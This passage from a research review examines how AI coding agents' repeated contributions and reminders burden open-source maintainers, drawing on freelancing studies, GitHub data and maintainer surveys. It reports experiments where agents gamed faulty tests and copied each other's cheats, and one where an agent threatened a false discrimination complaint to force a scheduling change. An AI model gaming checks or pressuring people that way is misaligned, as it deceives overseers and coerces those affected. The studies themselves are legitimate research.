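What matters, though, is how the agents found the bug, not that they are agents. If ten operators each had an agent working on a different product, and all ten agents hit the same crash, their reports describe ten separate encounters even if the wording is identical. A maintainer who counted them as one would underestimate the problem. Separate accounts don't show whether the encounters were separate, because one operator can have several accounts, and different people can run the same tool over the same code. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) cites Linus Torvalds's complaint that duplicates from different people using the same tools had made the Linux kernel's security list almost unmanageable.

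Duplication is common among pull requests too. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests from agents and found that 142 repeated work in an existing pull request. Some of those existing pull requests may have come from people, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents repeat each other.

### Reviewers' time as a commons

Each operator sees only their own requests, but all of them draw on the same reviewers' limited time. Baltes and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's name for the overuse of a shared resource. In Hardin's example, each herder gets the full benefit of adding a cow, while all the herders share the harm from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. A contributor gains from submitting more, but the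 reviewer has more work and everyone else in the queue waits longer.

The same reasoning applies to reminders. Suppose a reminder takes 5 minutes of the maintainer's time that would otherwise have gone to another contributor. A person who needs 10 minutes to write it will send it only if they expect to gain more than 10 minutes' worth. The reminder is worthwhile overall only if the gain exceeds the 15 minutes it takes both people, so people send some wasteful reminders too. An agent will send one for any gain above three seconds, even though a gain below about five minutes is worth less to the operator than the time the maintainer loses.

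In both cases the wasteful range is five minutes wide, because the sender ignores the five minutes the recipient spends answering. But there are probably far more matters worth two minutes to somebody than matters worth twelve. The effort of writing kept people from sending reminders about the trivial ones, although nobody designed it to. It also blocked some useful reminders. A reminder worth eight minutes isn't worth a person's time to write, but it does more good than harm if an agent sends it.

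More accurate agents wouldn't remove the problem. According to Baltes and colleagues, total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one. They write that the curl project was still receiving a high volume of accurate AI-assisted reports in October 2026, after invented ones had largely disappeared.

Maintainers can restrict access to reviewers' time, unlike Hardin's pasture, which was open to all. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that kept shared resources healthy by setting and enforcing their own rules, and Baltes and colleagues propose that software projects do the same. They want each project to state what evidence a contribution must include and to apply the same rules whether or not AI helped write it.

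### What it costs to stop answering

The war of attrition works only if each refusal takes the maintainer some effort. A maintainer who closes a thread and mutes it spends perhaps a minute, and later reminders take no effort. They could also set up an automatic reply that keeps refusing for as long as the agent keeps asking. On this view, nobody has to keep responding to the agent.

This objection is serious, and the theory probably fails in the simplest case, where one agent keeps repeating itself in one thread from one account. The objection also explains why the prediction that 99% of maintainers give in at once is unrealistic. But closing a thread has drawbacks too.

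A closed thread may contain a valid report. If 30% of the 40 threads in the load example matter, closing all of them unread saves the maintainer 200 minutes but loses 12 reports they would have wanted. Saving less than 17 minutes per lost report isn't worth it if one of them describes a security hole. Past rejections aren't a safe guide either, because a rejected request isn't always a bad one. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from agents reflected clear failures by the agent. The others weren't necessarily worth merging, since many may have been duplicates or unwanted.

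Automatic closing can make the same mistakes faster. Baltes and colleagues advise maintainers to measure a tool's error rate in their own project before letting it close even duplicate reports without human review.

After a maintainer closes a thread or blocks an account, an agent can open a new pull request, raise the issue somewhere else or return under another name. If recognising and closing each attempt takes a minute, a maintainer for whom holding out is worth 60 minutes can do so for 60 rounds instead of 12, but the agent can still keep going for 1,200. To spend no time on these attempts, the maintainer needs a barrier that works without their attention, which is also the kind most likely to shut out strangers with something useful to say.

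Refusing is unpleasant as well as time-consuming. Maintainers in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* describe sifting through worthless submissions for the few from genuine newcomers, and one says that rejecting a submission takes longer than writing the code would have. One organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Another had stopped assigning issues to anyone, and a participant on a mailing list for mentors reported that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout. These accounts concern AI-generated contributions in general, not just reminders, but they suggest that tired maintainers are at least as likely to withdraw as to give in, and that withdrawing mostly hurts other contributors.

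### Pressure without intent

These mechanisms can wear the maintainer down even if nobody intends it. Maynard Smith's model describes animals whose persistence evolved through natural selection. Continuing to refuse takes the maintainer the same effort whether the sender is trying to exhaust them or has forgotten that the agent exists.

Developers' own accounts of AI contributions fit this. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) studied 1,154 posts from online discussions of AI slop. They distinguish slop from spam, which serves a commercial or criminal interest, and note that slop can come from good-faith contributions. They selected discussions that used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts come mostly from places where people were already complaining and can't show how common the problem is.

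A careless reminder is not always pressure. An agent that sends one message after a refusal and then stops only wastes five minutes of the maintainer's time. An agent exerts pressure without intent when it would continue whatever the maintainer answered, and each further message takes some of the maintainer's attention even if they ignore it. Agents that stop when refused can still create load, because forty operators with one thread each take up as much time as one operator with forty, and none of the forty can see the total.

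Intent does affect how easily the maintainer can end the pressure. A person who is being a nuisance by accident will usually stop when told. An unattended agent may be the only reader of a request to stop, and unless its instructions provide for such a request, its operator may never learn of the complaint.

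## Experiments: what happens when effort becomes cheap and when agents copy each other

Signalling theory predicts that a message stops being evidence of commitment once anyone can produce it without effort. Economists have tested this on job applications, using one website's records of how long people took to write them before and after AI tools arrived. An application has more content than a reminder, and people usually send it only once. But the reader's problem is similar, since every applicant wants the job and the employer has little time to find out who deserves it.

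### Ninety seconds of effort

Galdin and Silbert studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on a job post and their application. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average was 1.47 minutes.

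To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model grade it on nine criteria. Five measured whether the writer had engaged with the particular job, for example by showing they had read the details, and counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as grammar and a professional tone. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and freelancers who pasted almost the same text into several applications got no credit for engaging with the job. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

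Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay for tailoring. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, an application that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring (a typical difference between applications) had the same advantage as one that asked for $25.67 less. An application's general qualities made no detectable difference. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because the same freelancer scored higher when they took longer, and among those hired, doubling the time spent on the application went with a chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating that was about 3.5 percentage points higher. Employers could therefore learn something useful from a minute and a half of effort. A reminder takes a person about as little time, so the little effort it takes doesn't alone show that it never carried information.

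By the spring of 2024, the advantage of a score one standard deviation higher had fallen to $14.85. Scores had also spread out, so the effect of each extra point on hiring fell by a larger share, almost two-thirds. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

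A high score also stopped predicting a five-star rating. The time a freelancer spent still predicted one almost as well as before, and doubling it was now associated with a chance about 3.2 percentage points higher. This comparison is based on 8,185 freelancers hired before ChatGPT and 1,659 hired after. Attention was still a sign of good work, but employers could no longer tell from the text which freelancers had been attentive. Maintainers may likewise be unable to tell from the text which operators were attentive.

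Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals and choose by price and by what the website shows about each freelancer, such as past ratings. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for the proposals because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able freelancers also tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage once employers relied more on price.

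The simulation describes an extreme case, because real employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. Employers in the simulation also end up slightly better off, because a 5% fall in wages more than makes up for the weaker hires. Maintainers who spent their time on the wrong bug reports would get no such saving.

### Employers discount everyone's letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of Freelancer.com's writing tool, using data on 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. The website launched the tool on 19 April without advance notice, and only for members on its more expensive plans. Employers couldn't see who had it.

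To measure the tool's effect on the letters, Cui and colleagues compared 3,853 freelancers who had access with 14,395 who didn't. They measured how much each group's letters changed after the launch and took the difference between the two changes. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally, but not anything that affected one group more. GPT-4 could have done that, since it came out only a month before the launch, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that its effect on each group had settled by then.

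Tailoring was measured by how many of the important words in a letter also appeared in the job post. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Freelancers who had tailored their letters least gained the most, so letters became more alike. Access also seemed to bring 5.2% more callbacks (private messages from the employer), but that result did not hold up under further checks.

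The 52% fall in the correlation between tailoring and callbacks comes from a different comparison, of all applications before and after the launch. Before the launch, a letter that completely matched the job post was 3.7 percentage points more likely to get a callback than one that didn't match at all. Afterwards, the difference was 1.8 points. This comparison has no control group, so the general spread of ChatGPT may account for some of the fall. But the drop appeared within the first month, which suggests that the tool played a part. Employers who had hired someone before the launch discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for those who had not.

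People who didn't use the tool lost credibility too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT, which the website could not detect, but the pattern is what Bayes' rule predicts when a reader can't tell two kinds of sender apart.

Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. Maintainers can likewise give more weight to people who have contributed before. Cui and colleagues note that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers. In open source, it would count against a stranger who has found a serious bug.

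Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in how often employers interviewed, hired or got a finished job. Most of this fits the simulation, in which the share of jobs filled hardly fell and the main change was in who got them. They did not measure the ability of the people hired. The wage result is harder to reconcile with the simulation, in which wages fell by 5%, but five months may have been too short for freelancers to change their prices.

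The attention a person gives to an AI draft may still show in the final text. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the AI tool's drafts within a minute of generating them. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given an average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the editing may not have caused the offers, because people may spend longer on jobs that suit them.

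The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data also drew more applications, rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in the months after the tool's launch, and suggest that the website's quotas may explain this. Members on the free plan could apply for 6 jobs a month, and those on the cheapest plan that included the tool could apply for 100.

### When AI help makes a message more informative

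Cowgill and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew each writer's actual experience. They recruited 343 people online, each with experience in only one of two fields, such as data science or management consulting. Everyone wrote a pitch for a job or a business idea in each field, first unaided and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience read eight pitches each, knew which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field. Half of the pitches came from writers who had that experience.

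The evaluators made 4% to 9% more errors when ChatGPT had helped the writers, depending on the measure. The increase was small, and on the simplest measure, the average squared error, it could not be distinguished from chance. The evaluators put the average probability that a writer was experienced at 45% with and without ChatGPT, but with ChatGPT they had more trouble telling which ones were. They were also willing to pay about 8% more for other evidence, such as a background check.

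The model behind the experiment gives an exact condition for AI help to improve a reader's judgement. The quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI and some random noise. Effort turns out to be the same for everyone, so it doesn't help the reader. Let *E*, *B* and *N* be the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and let *C* be the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more from AI. The share of the variation in expertise that the pitch reveals is then

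(*E* + *C*)² / [*E* × (*E* + *B* + *N* + 2*C*)].

Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the model with *E* and *N* equal to 1. Without AI, *B* and *C* are zero and the pitch reveals half of the variation. With AI, they set *B* to 2. If AI helps experts and novices equally on average, *C* is still zero and the share falls to a quarter, because the reader can't tell a skilled writer from one who happened to get a large boost. The pitch reveals more than it did without AI only if *C* is above about 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between expertise and boost. If *C* is 1, the pitch reveals two-thirds.

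Across the whole experiment, the covariance was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts much more than novices, and the evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still know the terms of their field and can use them to steer ChatGPT, which novices can't do. An agent that helps somebody describe a real crash in good English could help a maintainer in the same way.

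A bare reminder from an agent that always follows up cannot meet this condition, since every bug gets the same help.

The experiment has limits. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Fradkin doubted that online study participants paid $12 an hour were experts at all, and Cowgill agreed that the paper was a proof of concept. The participants also used ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. The Freelancer.com studies, which cover real hiring decisions, found a much larger loss.

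### Whether parallel agents act independently

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes even when they can't communicate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can also see each other's work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the predictions and analysis in advance. The experiments measured cheating on programming tasks, so they bear on reminders only indirectly, by showing how much one agent's behaviour depends on another's.

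Each task came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had cheated, usually by having its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was enough to produce most of the effect:

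| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they had that sentence and no teammates' work to look at, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Agents can therefore act alike because they share an instruction, even if none of them has seen what the others did.

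Different wording doesn't show that agents acted independently either. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Ten comments that confirm a bug in different words could likewise all stem from the first comment in the thread.

Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results still cheated. Rejected pull requests also stay visible to other agents, but the experiment is only loosely comparable to reminders, because agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code always failed. They can't learn how to succeed from a reminder that was refused.

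How strongly agents influenced each other depended on the model and the task, both of which an operator chooses. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

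Warnings helped if they came early enough. When the record contained one cheater and the cheat wasn't labeled, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning from an honest agent in the team's chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Where the warning appears seems to matter too, since a note above an honest agent's code in the shared file made almost no difference.

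### Pressure between agents

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent gives in to pressure from another agent. One agent managed a professor's calendar, and others asked for meetings on behalf of students. The researchers had one student's agent threaten to report the professor for discrimination unless the professor cancelled an existing commitment and accepted a particular time. In some runs, the student's agent asked more gently for special consideration instead.

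The pressure worked in 30% of runs when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in 10% when one of them, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the team's main tests had only ten runs per setting. The result also provides little evidence about how a human maintainer would respond to a fifth polite reminder, because the pressure consisted of threats and appeals and was directed at an agent.

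The same team's tests with honest agents are closer to effortless repetition. When one student's agent and the professor's agent both used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange a single meeting, a task that should take only a few. They kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking it. With Claude Opus 4.8 in one of the two roles, the average was 19. The agents continued without being told to persist because nothing made them stop. A maintainer who sets up an automatic refusal might start a similar loop if the other agent answers every message.

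### The missing comparison

None of these five studies sent people identical repeated requests labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and none recorded what agents do after a maintainer refuses them. They therefore don't test whether the same persistence means something different from an agent than from a person. The case for treating the two differently rests on theory and on what happened to job applications.

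Researchers could test directly whether maintainers learn less from an agent's reminders. They could show maintainers the same bug report followed by zero, two or five reminders, tell a random half that an agent had sent everything, and ask them all how likely the bug is to matter. To find out whether maintainers should learn less from an agent's reminders, researchers would need reports whose importance they already knew, just as Cowgill and colleagues knew which writers had experience.

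Testing for exhaustion would take longer, because participants would have to refuse a request, receive it again several times with no new argument, and decide each time whether to refuse again. Researchers would probably have to pay people to take part, since sending invented requests to real projects would take up maintainers' scarce time. Agents are easier to study because a researcher can refuse thousands of their requests, with or without a reason, and count how many they resubmit.

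## Repository data: how agents' contributions persist in practice

GitHub publishes when each pull request opened, who commented on it and how it ended, so researchers can study what agents do in real projects. Most have counted how many requests are submitted and merged. None of the studies covered here counts reminders separately, but GitHub's records also show how much authors write after submitting, how often they object to a refusal and what ends the exchange.

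### More pull requests, and fewer merges for one-time contributors

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* compares projects' traffic in 2025 with a forecast of what it would have been without the spread of AI tools. The researchers chose 294 busy projects with at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and collected 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from January 2023 to December 2025. They used a statistical model called a Bayesian structural time series to estimate the usual weekly level and variation of each figure from 2023 and 2024, then project it into 2025. The estimated effect is the gap between this projection, called the counterfactual, and the real figures.

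The projects together received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, an excess of 6.8%. That averages fewer than two a week per project, but the projects differed widely. Kibana, Elastic's data-visualisation tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the estimated excess.

Recurring contributors sent about 497 of the extra 520. This group includes everyone with more than one pull request or issue in a project, so it mixes the project's own staff and regular volunteers with strangers who keep coming back. One-time contributors sent only about 25 more a week than forecast, but their merge ratio (the share of their pull requests that projects merged) was 18.18% lower, a fall of about nine percentage points from roughly a half to two-fifths. Resubmission can't explain the fall, because each of these accounts sent a project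 only one request.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The merge ratio fell by 3.45% for recurring contributors and by 1.06% for all contributors combined. The combined figure should normally lie between the figures for the two groups, but here it does not, so the separate forecasts are not quite consistent.

The study's evidence about causes is also limited because it treats 2025 as the year AI arrived. The researchers chose that year because maintainers' complaints clustered in it and AI-assisted programming had become routine. They could not see who used AI, and they had no comparison group of projects that AI had not reached. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, such as growth in GitHub's membership or more job-seekers wanting to fill out their profiles. Some contributors were already using AI in 2023 and 2024, which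 could make the estimate too low. As a check, the researchers reran the model as if the change had come in January 2024. It correctly showed no effect on pull requests but showed a false one on issues, so the study provides little evidence about bug reports.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, found no broad fall in merge rates after projects adopted AI assistants, in data up to March 2026. They identified projects by the AI chat logs that developers had saved alongside the code. Most of these projects were small, and the chats came from people already working on them. This may help explain the result, since a developer who uses AI on their own project doesn't have to persuade a stranger to review the code.

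Neither study separates repeated requests from new ones. If a contributor closes a rejected pull request and submits the same change again, both studies count two requests. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* also excludes accounts marked as bots, so it omits agents that work openly under their own names but includes those that use a person's account.

### What practitioners would change

The same researchers interviewed 11 maintainers about how projects were coping and drew 11 possible measures from their answers. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one.

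| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests before review | 73% |
| Closing requests with obvious warning signs unread | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their own changes | 67% |
| Requiring contributors to disclose AI use | 63% |
| Asking for intent or permission before review | 62% |
| Fitting AI policy to the project's mission | 60% |
| Flagging risky requests by signs such as account age or bursts of activity | 58% |
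| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's plan before the code | 43% |
| Verifying identity or requiring an endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting of requests among more people | 34% |

None of the 11 measures limits how often somebody may send a reminder or resubmit after a refusal. Flagging bursts of activity comes closest, but it mainly targets many requests sent at once, not the same request sent repeatedly. The researchers found no measure in the 83 substantive written answers that the interviews had missed. This suggests that repeated asking was not the main complaint, although the survey did not ask about it directly and people chose whether to respond.

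Support was lowest for the measure that most obviously requires more volunteers. The two most popular measures take little extra work, but the researchers warn that restricting contributions may affect newcomers' rough first attempts the most.

Reviewers also complain about contributors who disappear. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents were more willing to review AI-written work if the contributor answered questions and someone would maintain the code after it was merged. For newcomers, visible participation in the current review mattered more than the reputation on their profile. So if a limit on agents' messages also covered answers to reviewers, it would take away something reviewers want.

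### What happens to requests that maintainers call slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined individual pull requests that maintainers had rejected or marked as worthless. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests with a title or label containing "slop" or a similar term, because maintainers sometimes rename or tag such requests. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. Two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the command-line toolkit Click, accounted for 42% of them.

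The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that level until the data ended in July. Some of the rise may reflect the spread of the word "slop". Other projects may face the same problem without using the word, so Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

These threads are short, which is evidence that authors don't routinely try to wear maintainers down. They average 2.26 comments, including those from bots, and the median is 1. People and bots other than the author wrote 1.83 of the 2.26, which leaves about 0.43 for the author, or fewer than one comment for every two pull requests. Raskin and colleagues compare the 2.26 average with about three comments in a study of ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools.

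Only 4.1% of authors protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their request. Raskin and colleagues counted many reactions as protest, including questioning the decision, denying AI use, asking the maintainer to reopen the request and insulting the maintainer. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 requests, so persistence seldom worked. But a maintainer who had given in would have had little reason to label the request as slop, so this sample would miss many cases in which persistence wore the maintainer down.

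The threads are also short partly because requests were closed quickly. Of the requests that maintainers or others closed without merging, half were closed within about six and a half hours, long before it would be polite to send a reminder. For 439 requests, maintainers gave no reason, so the author had nothing specific to answer. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue but note that some projects may have a policy of not replying.

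The requests came from 1,074 accounts. The median account had one flagged request and the most prolific had 52. Subtracting one request for each account leaves 712, or 40% of the total, so at most 712 could be visible resubmissions. The real number is probably much lower, because people who send several pull requests usually want to change different things. The account with 52 is better evidence of load than of exhaustion. GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider has open.

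Some resubmissions are also welcome. Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, uses a bot to close suspected slop, and the bot's message invites authors to resubmit if they think the closure was a mistake. An agent that resubmits once for this reason is following the project's procedure.

It is unknown how many of the 1,786 requests came from agents. Only 13.9% of authors disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6% disclosed it after a maintainer asked. For the rest, the sample relies on maintainers' judgement, and some of those authors may have been inexperienced people who wrote poor code without AI.

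### What agents do after submitting

To study agents more directly, researchers look for pull requests that carry an agent's name or some other trace of it. Many use the AIDev dataset. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 932,791 pull requests that agents created between January and August 2025. Most of the detailed work covers about 33,600 of them, from projects with at least 100 stars. The papers came out in 2026, but they describe agents that are more than a year old.

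Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, measured how often these agents abandoned a pull request after a person had commented on it. They counted a request as abandoned if it was rejected and no new code followed within 14 days of the feedback. Among 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, they report that 3.8% of the rejected ones met this definition. The rate was 10.0% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.9% for Cognition's Devin.

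A single new piece of code after the feedback was enough to keep a request out of the count, so the low average does not show that agents kept trying in the other 96% of cases, which also ended in rejection. The definition also leaves out requests that nobody closed. Other ways of counting give much higher rates. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were abandoned in 21.60% of cases when only people reviewed them and in 34.88% when only bots did.

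The gap between Codex and Devin is hard to interpret too. Of 392 projects in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 285 had received pull requests from only one agent. A difference between two agents may therefore come from the projects where people use them.

Many rejected pull requests never led to an exchange that an agent could abandon. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* covers 600 rejected pull requests, of which 228 (38%) closed without a meaningful response from a person. Requests from people are also often rejected without a clear reason. Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejected requests and found no clear reason in 69.0% of those from agents and 62.4% of those from people.

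Some agents close their own requests after a set period of inactivity. Nakashima and colleagues found that 32.1% of Devin's rejected requests closed because of inactivity, compared with 2.8% of people's. In one, Devin left the comment "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days." The Linux kernel's documentation recommends waiting at least 14 days before sending even a first reminder about a bug report. Devin's rule saves maintainers from reminders, but it also withdraws good fixes from projects where a volunteer needs eight days to reply.

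Technical failures, rather than fatigue, stop other agents. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 306 rejected bug fixes from four agents. They attributed 53 to inactivity, 23 to an agent that had failed or become unreachable, and 3 to the agent provider's limit on requests.

In the available records, most of the burden on maintainers comes from new submissions, and exchanges often end after one reply or none. This gives little support to the idea that agents commonly win by repeating one request. The clearest change is in how many requests one person can make. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer who submitted 164 pull requests with agents in three days, after submitting 176 without them in three years. This supports the argument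 that many polite requests can overload a maintainer.

### When the conversation continues

Agents often reply when a person reviews their code. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), about two-thirds of human review conversations about AI-written code continue beyond the first round. On average, conversations about AI-written code have 11.8% more rounds than those about human-written code, which average 1.76, a difference of only about a fifth of a round.

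Most of these extra messages are probably not pressure, since an agent that answers a reviewer's question is doing what the reviewer asked. They can still waste time. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* classifies nine of its 600 rejections as misalignment, a category that includes cases where an agent kept responding but failed to follow explicit instructions over several rounds, so the reviewer had to repeat them.

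Longer discussions do not seem to help agents get their pull requests merged. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), each additional reviewer comment is associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. If maintainers often gave in to agents out of exhaustion, agents' odds might be expected to rise as the discussion went on. The evidence is weak, however, because reviewers also comment more when there is more to correct.

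Merged pull requests show little back-and-forth either. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged requests from agents and found no visible cycle of feedback and revision in 79.1% of them. The agent revised its work after feedback in 7.7%, and reviewers added their own changes before the merge in another 7.7%. Some of those reviewers may have been tired of explaining what they wanted, but others may have found it quicker to make a small correction themselves.

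Much of this evidence does not concern outside contributors. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* finds that the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.63% of people's. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agents' pull requests were merged almost immediately. In many of these cases, a developer was probably using an agent on their own project, where the agent did not have to persuade anyone to accept its work.

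*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 pull requests from agents, almost all from Devin, with 953 from people in the same five projects. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests, compared with 53% of the people's. The projects merged about 95% of the approved requests from each group. The figures don't show how often either group asked for approval.

### What newer data add

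Publication dates make the evidence look newer than it is. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, dated November 2026, uses an expanded version of AIDev with 71,677 pull requests from six agents, but its data end in October 2025.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) shows how quickly review habits can change. Around May 2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without review. By February 2026, they merged about 12% that way, close to the 14% for people. The older finding that agents' work often gets no response may therefore no longer hold. With more review, agents have more chances to respond to reviewers and more refusals they could contest.

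Agents' own behavior can change even faster, because a developer can alter a stopping rule in one update. OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, already has a feature that lets agents come back on a schedule. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes how this feature sent agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about every four hours to browse, post and comment. An operator could have an agent check its unanswered pull requests in the same way. Evidence from 2025 that agents gave up early is therefore a poor guide to what agents with such a feature will do.

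### What the records leave out

Some of the worst exchanges are missing from public records. Of the 600 rejected requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 38 were no longer accessible when the researchers tried to read them. Seven threads disappeared after Raskin and colleagues collected their data but before they read them, and they suspect that others had vanished earlier. Maintainers may be more likely to delete a thread that has turned abusive, which would make persistent authors seem rarer than they are.

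Pull request data also leaves out private messages. People often report security flaws by email or through a closed form, so that attackers don't learn about them before there is a fix. A maintainer may get five messages about one supposed flaw without any of them appearing in a study of pull requests. Such a study also wouldn't include reminders that an agent sends by email or chat after a maintainer closes its request on GitHub.

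Researchers count accounts, but one operator can have many. On Moltbook, security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents each. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Moltbook had no limit on registrations, so the ratio on GitHub is probably much lower. Even so, an operator who returns under a new name after a block looks like a new contributor with one request. That would lower the number of flagged requests per author in Raskin and colleagues' data and could place a persistent operator among the one-time contributors in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*.

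Undisclosed AI use distorts the comparison between agents and people. Popescu and colleagues identify Codex and Copilot by the names of the branches (working copies of the code) they create, Devin and Google's Jules by their accounts, and Claude Code by a line it adds to its work. An operator can rename the branch or delete the line, and the pull request may then be counted in the human comparison group. The agents in these datasets are therefore mostly those whose operators did not hide them. Operators who expect maintainers to refuse an agent have the most reason to hide it, and some of them may be the least willing to accept a refusal.

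## Case reports: curl, the Linux kernel, matplotlib and xz

Some of the exchanges missing from pull request data are known because the people involved wrote about them. Their accounts include details that aren't in any dataset, such as how long a report took to answer or what instructions an agent had. They can't show how often such exchanges happen, because people tend to write about the ones that went unusually badly and rarely about a reminder that took two minutes to answer.

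### curl: from invented reports to accurate ones

curl, the data-transfer tool, has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports that the project receives, each of which claims that attackers could exploit some flaw. The figures count new reports, not reminders, so they are better evidence about load than about persistence.

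curl began paying a reward, or bounty, for genuine vulnerabilities in 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them. By then most reports were worthless. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, put the rate at about two reports a week, of which about 20% were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, for anything from half an hour to three hours each. One report therefore took between an hour and a half and twelve hours of people's time, and some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

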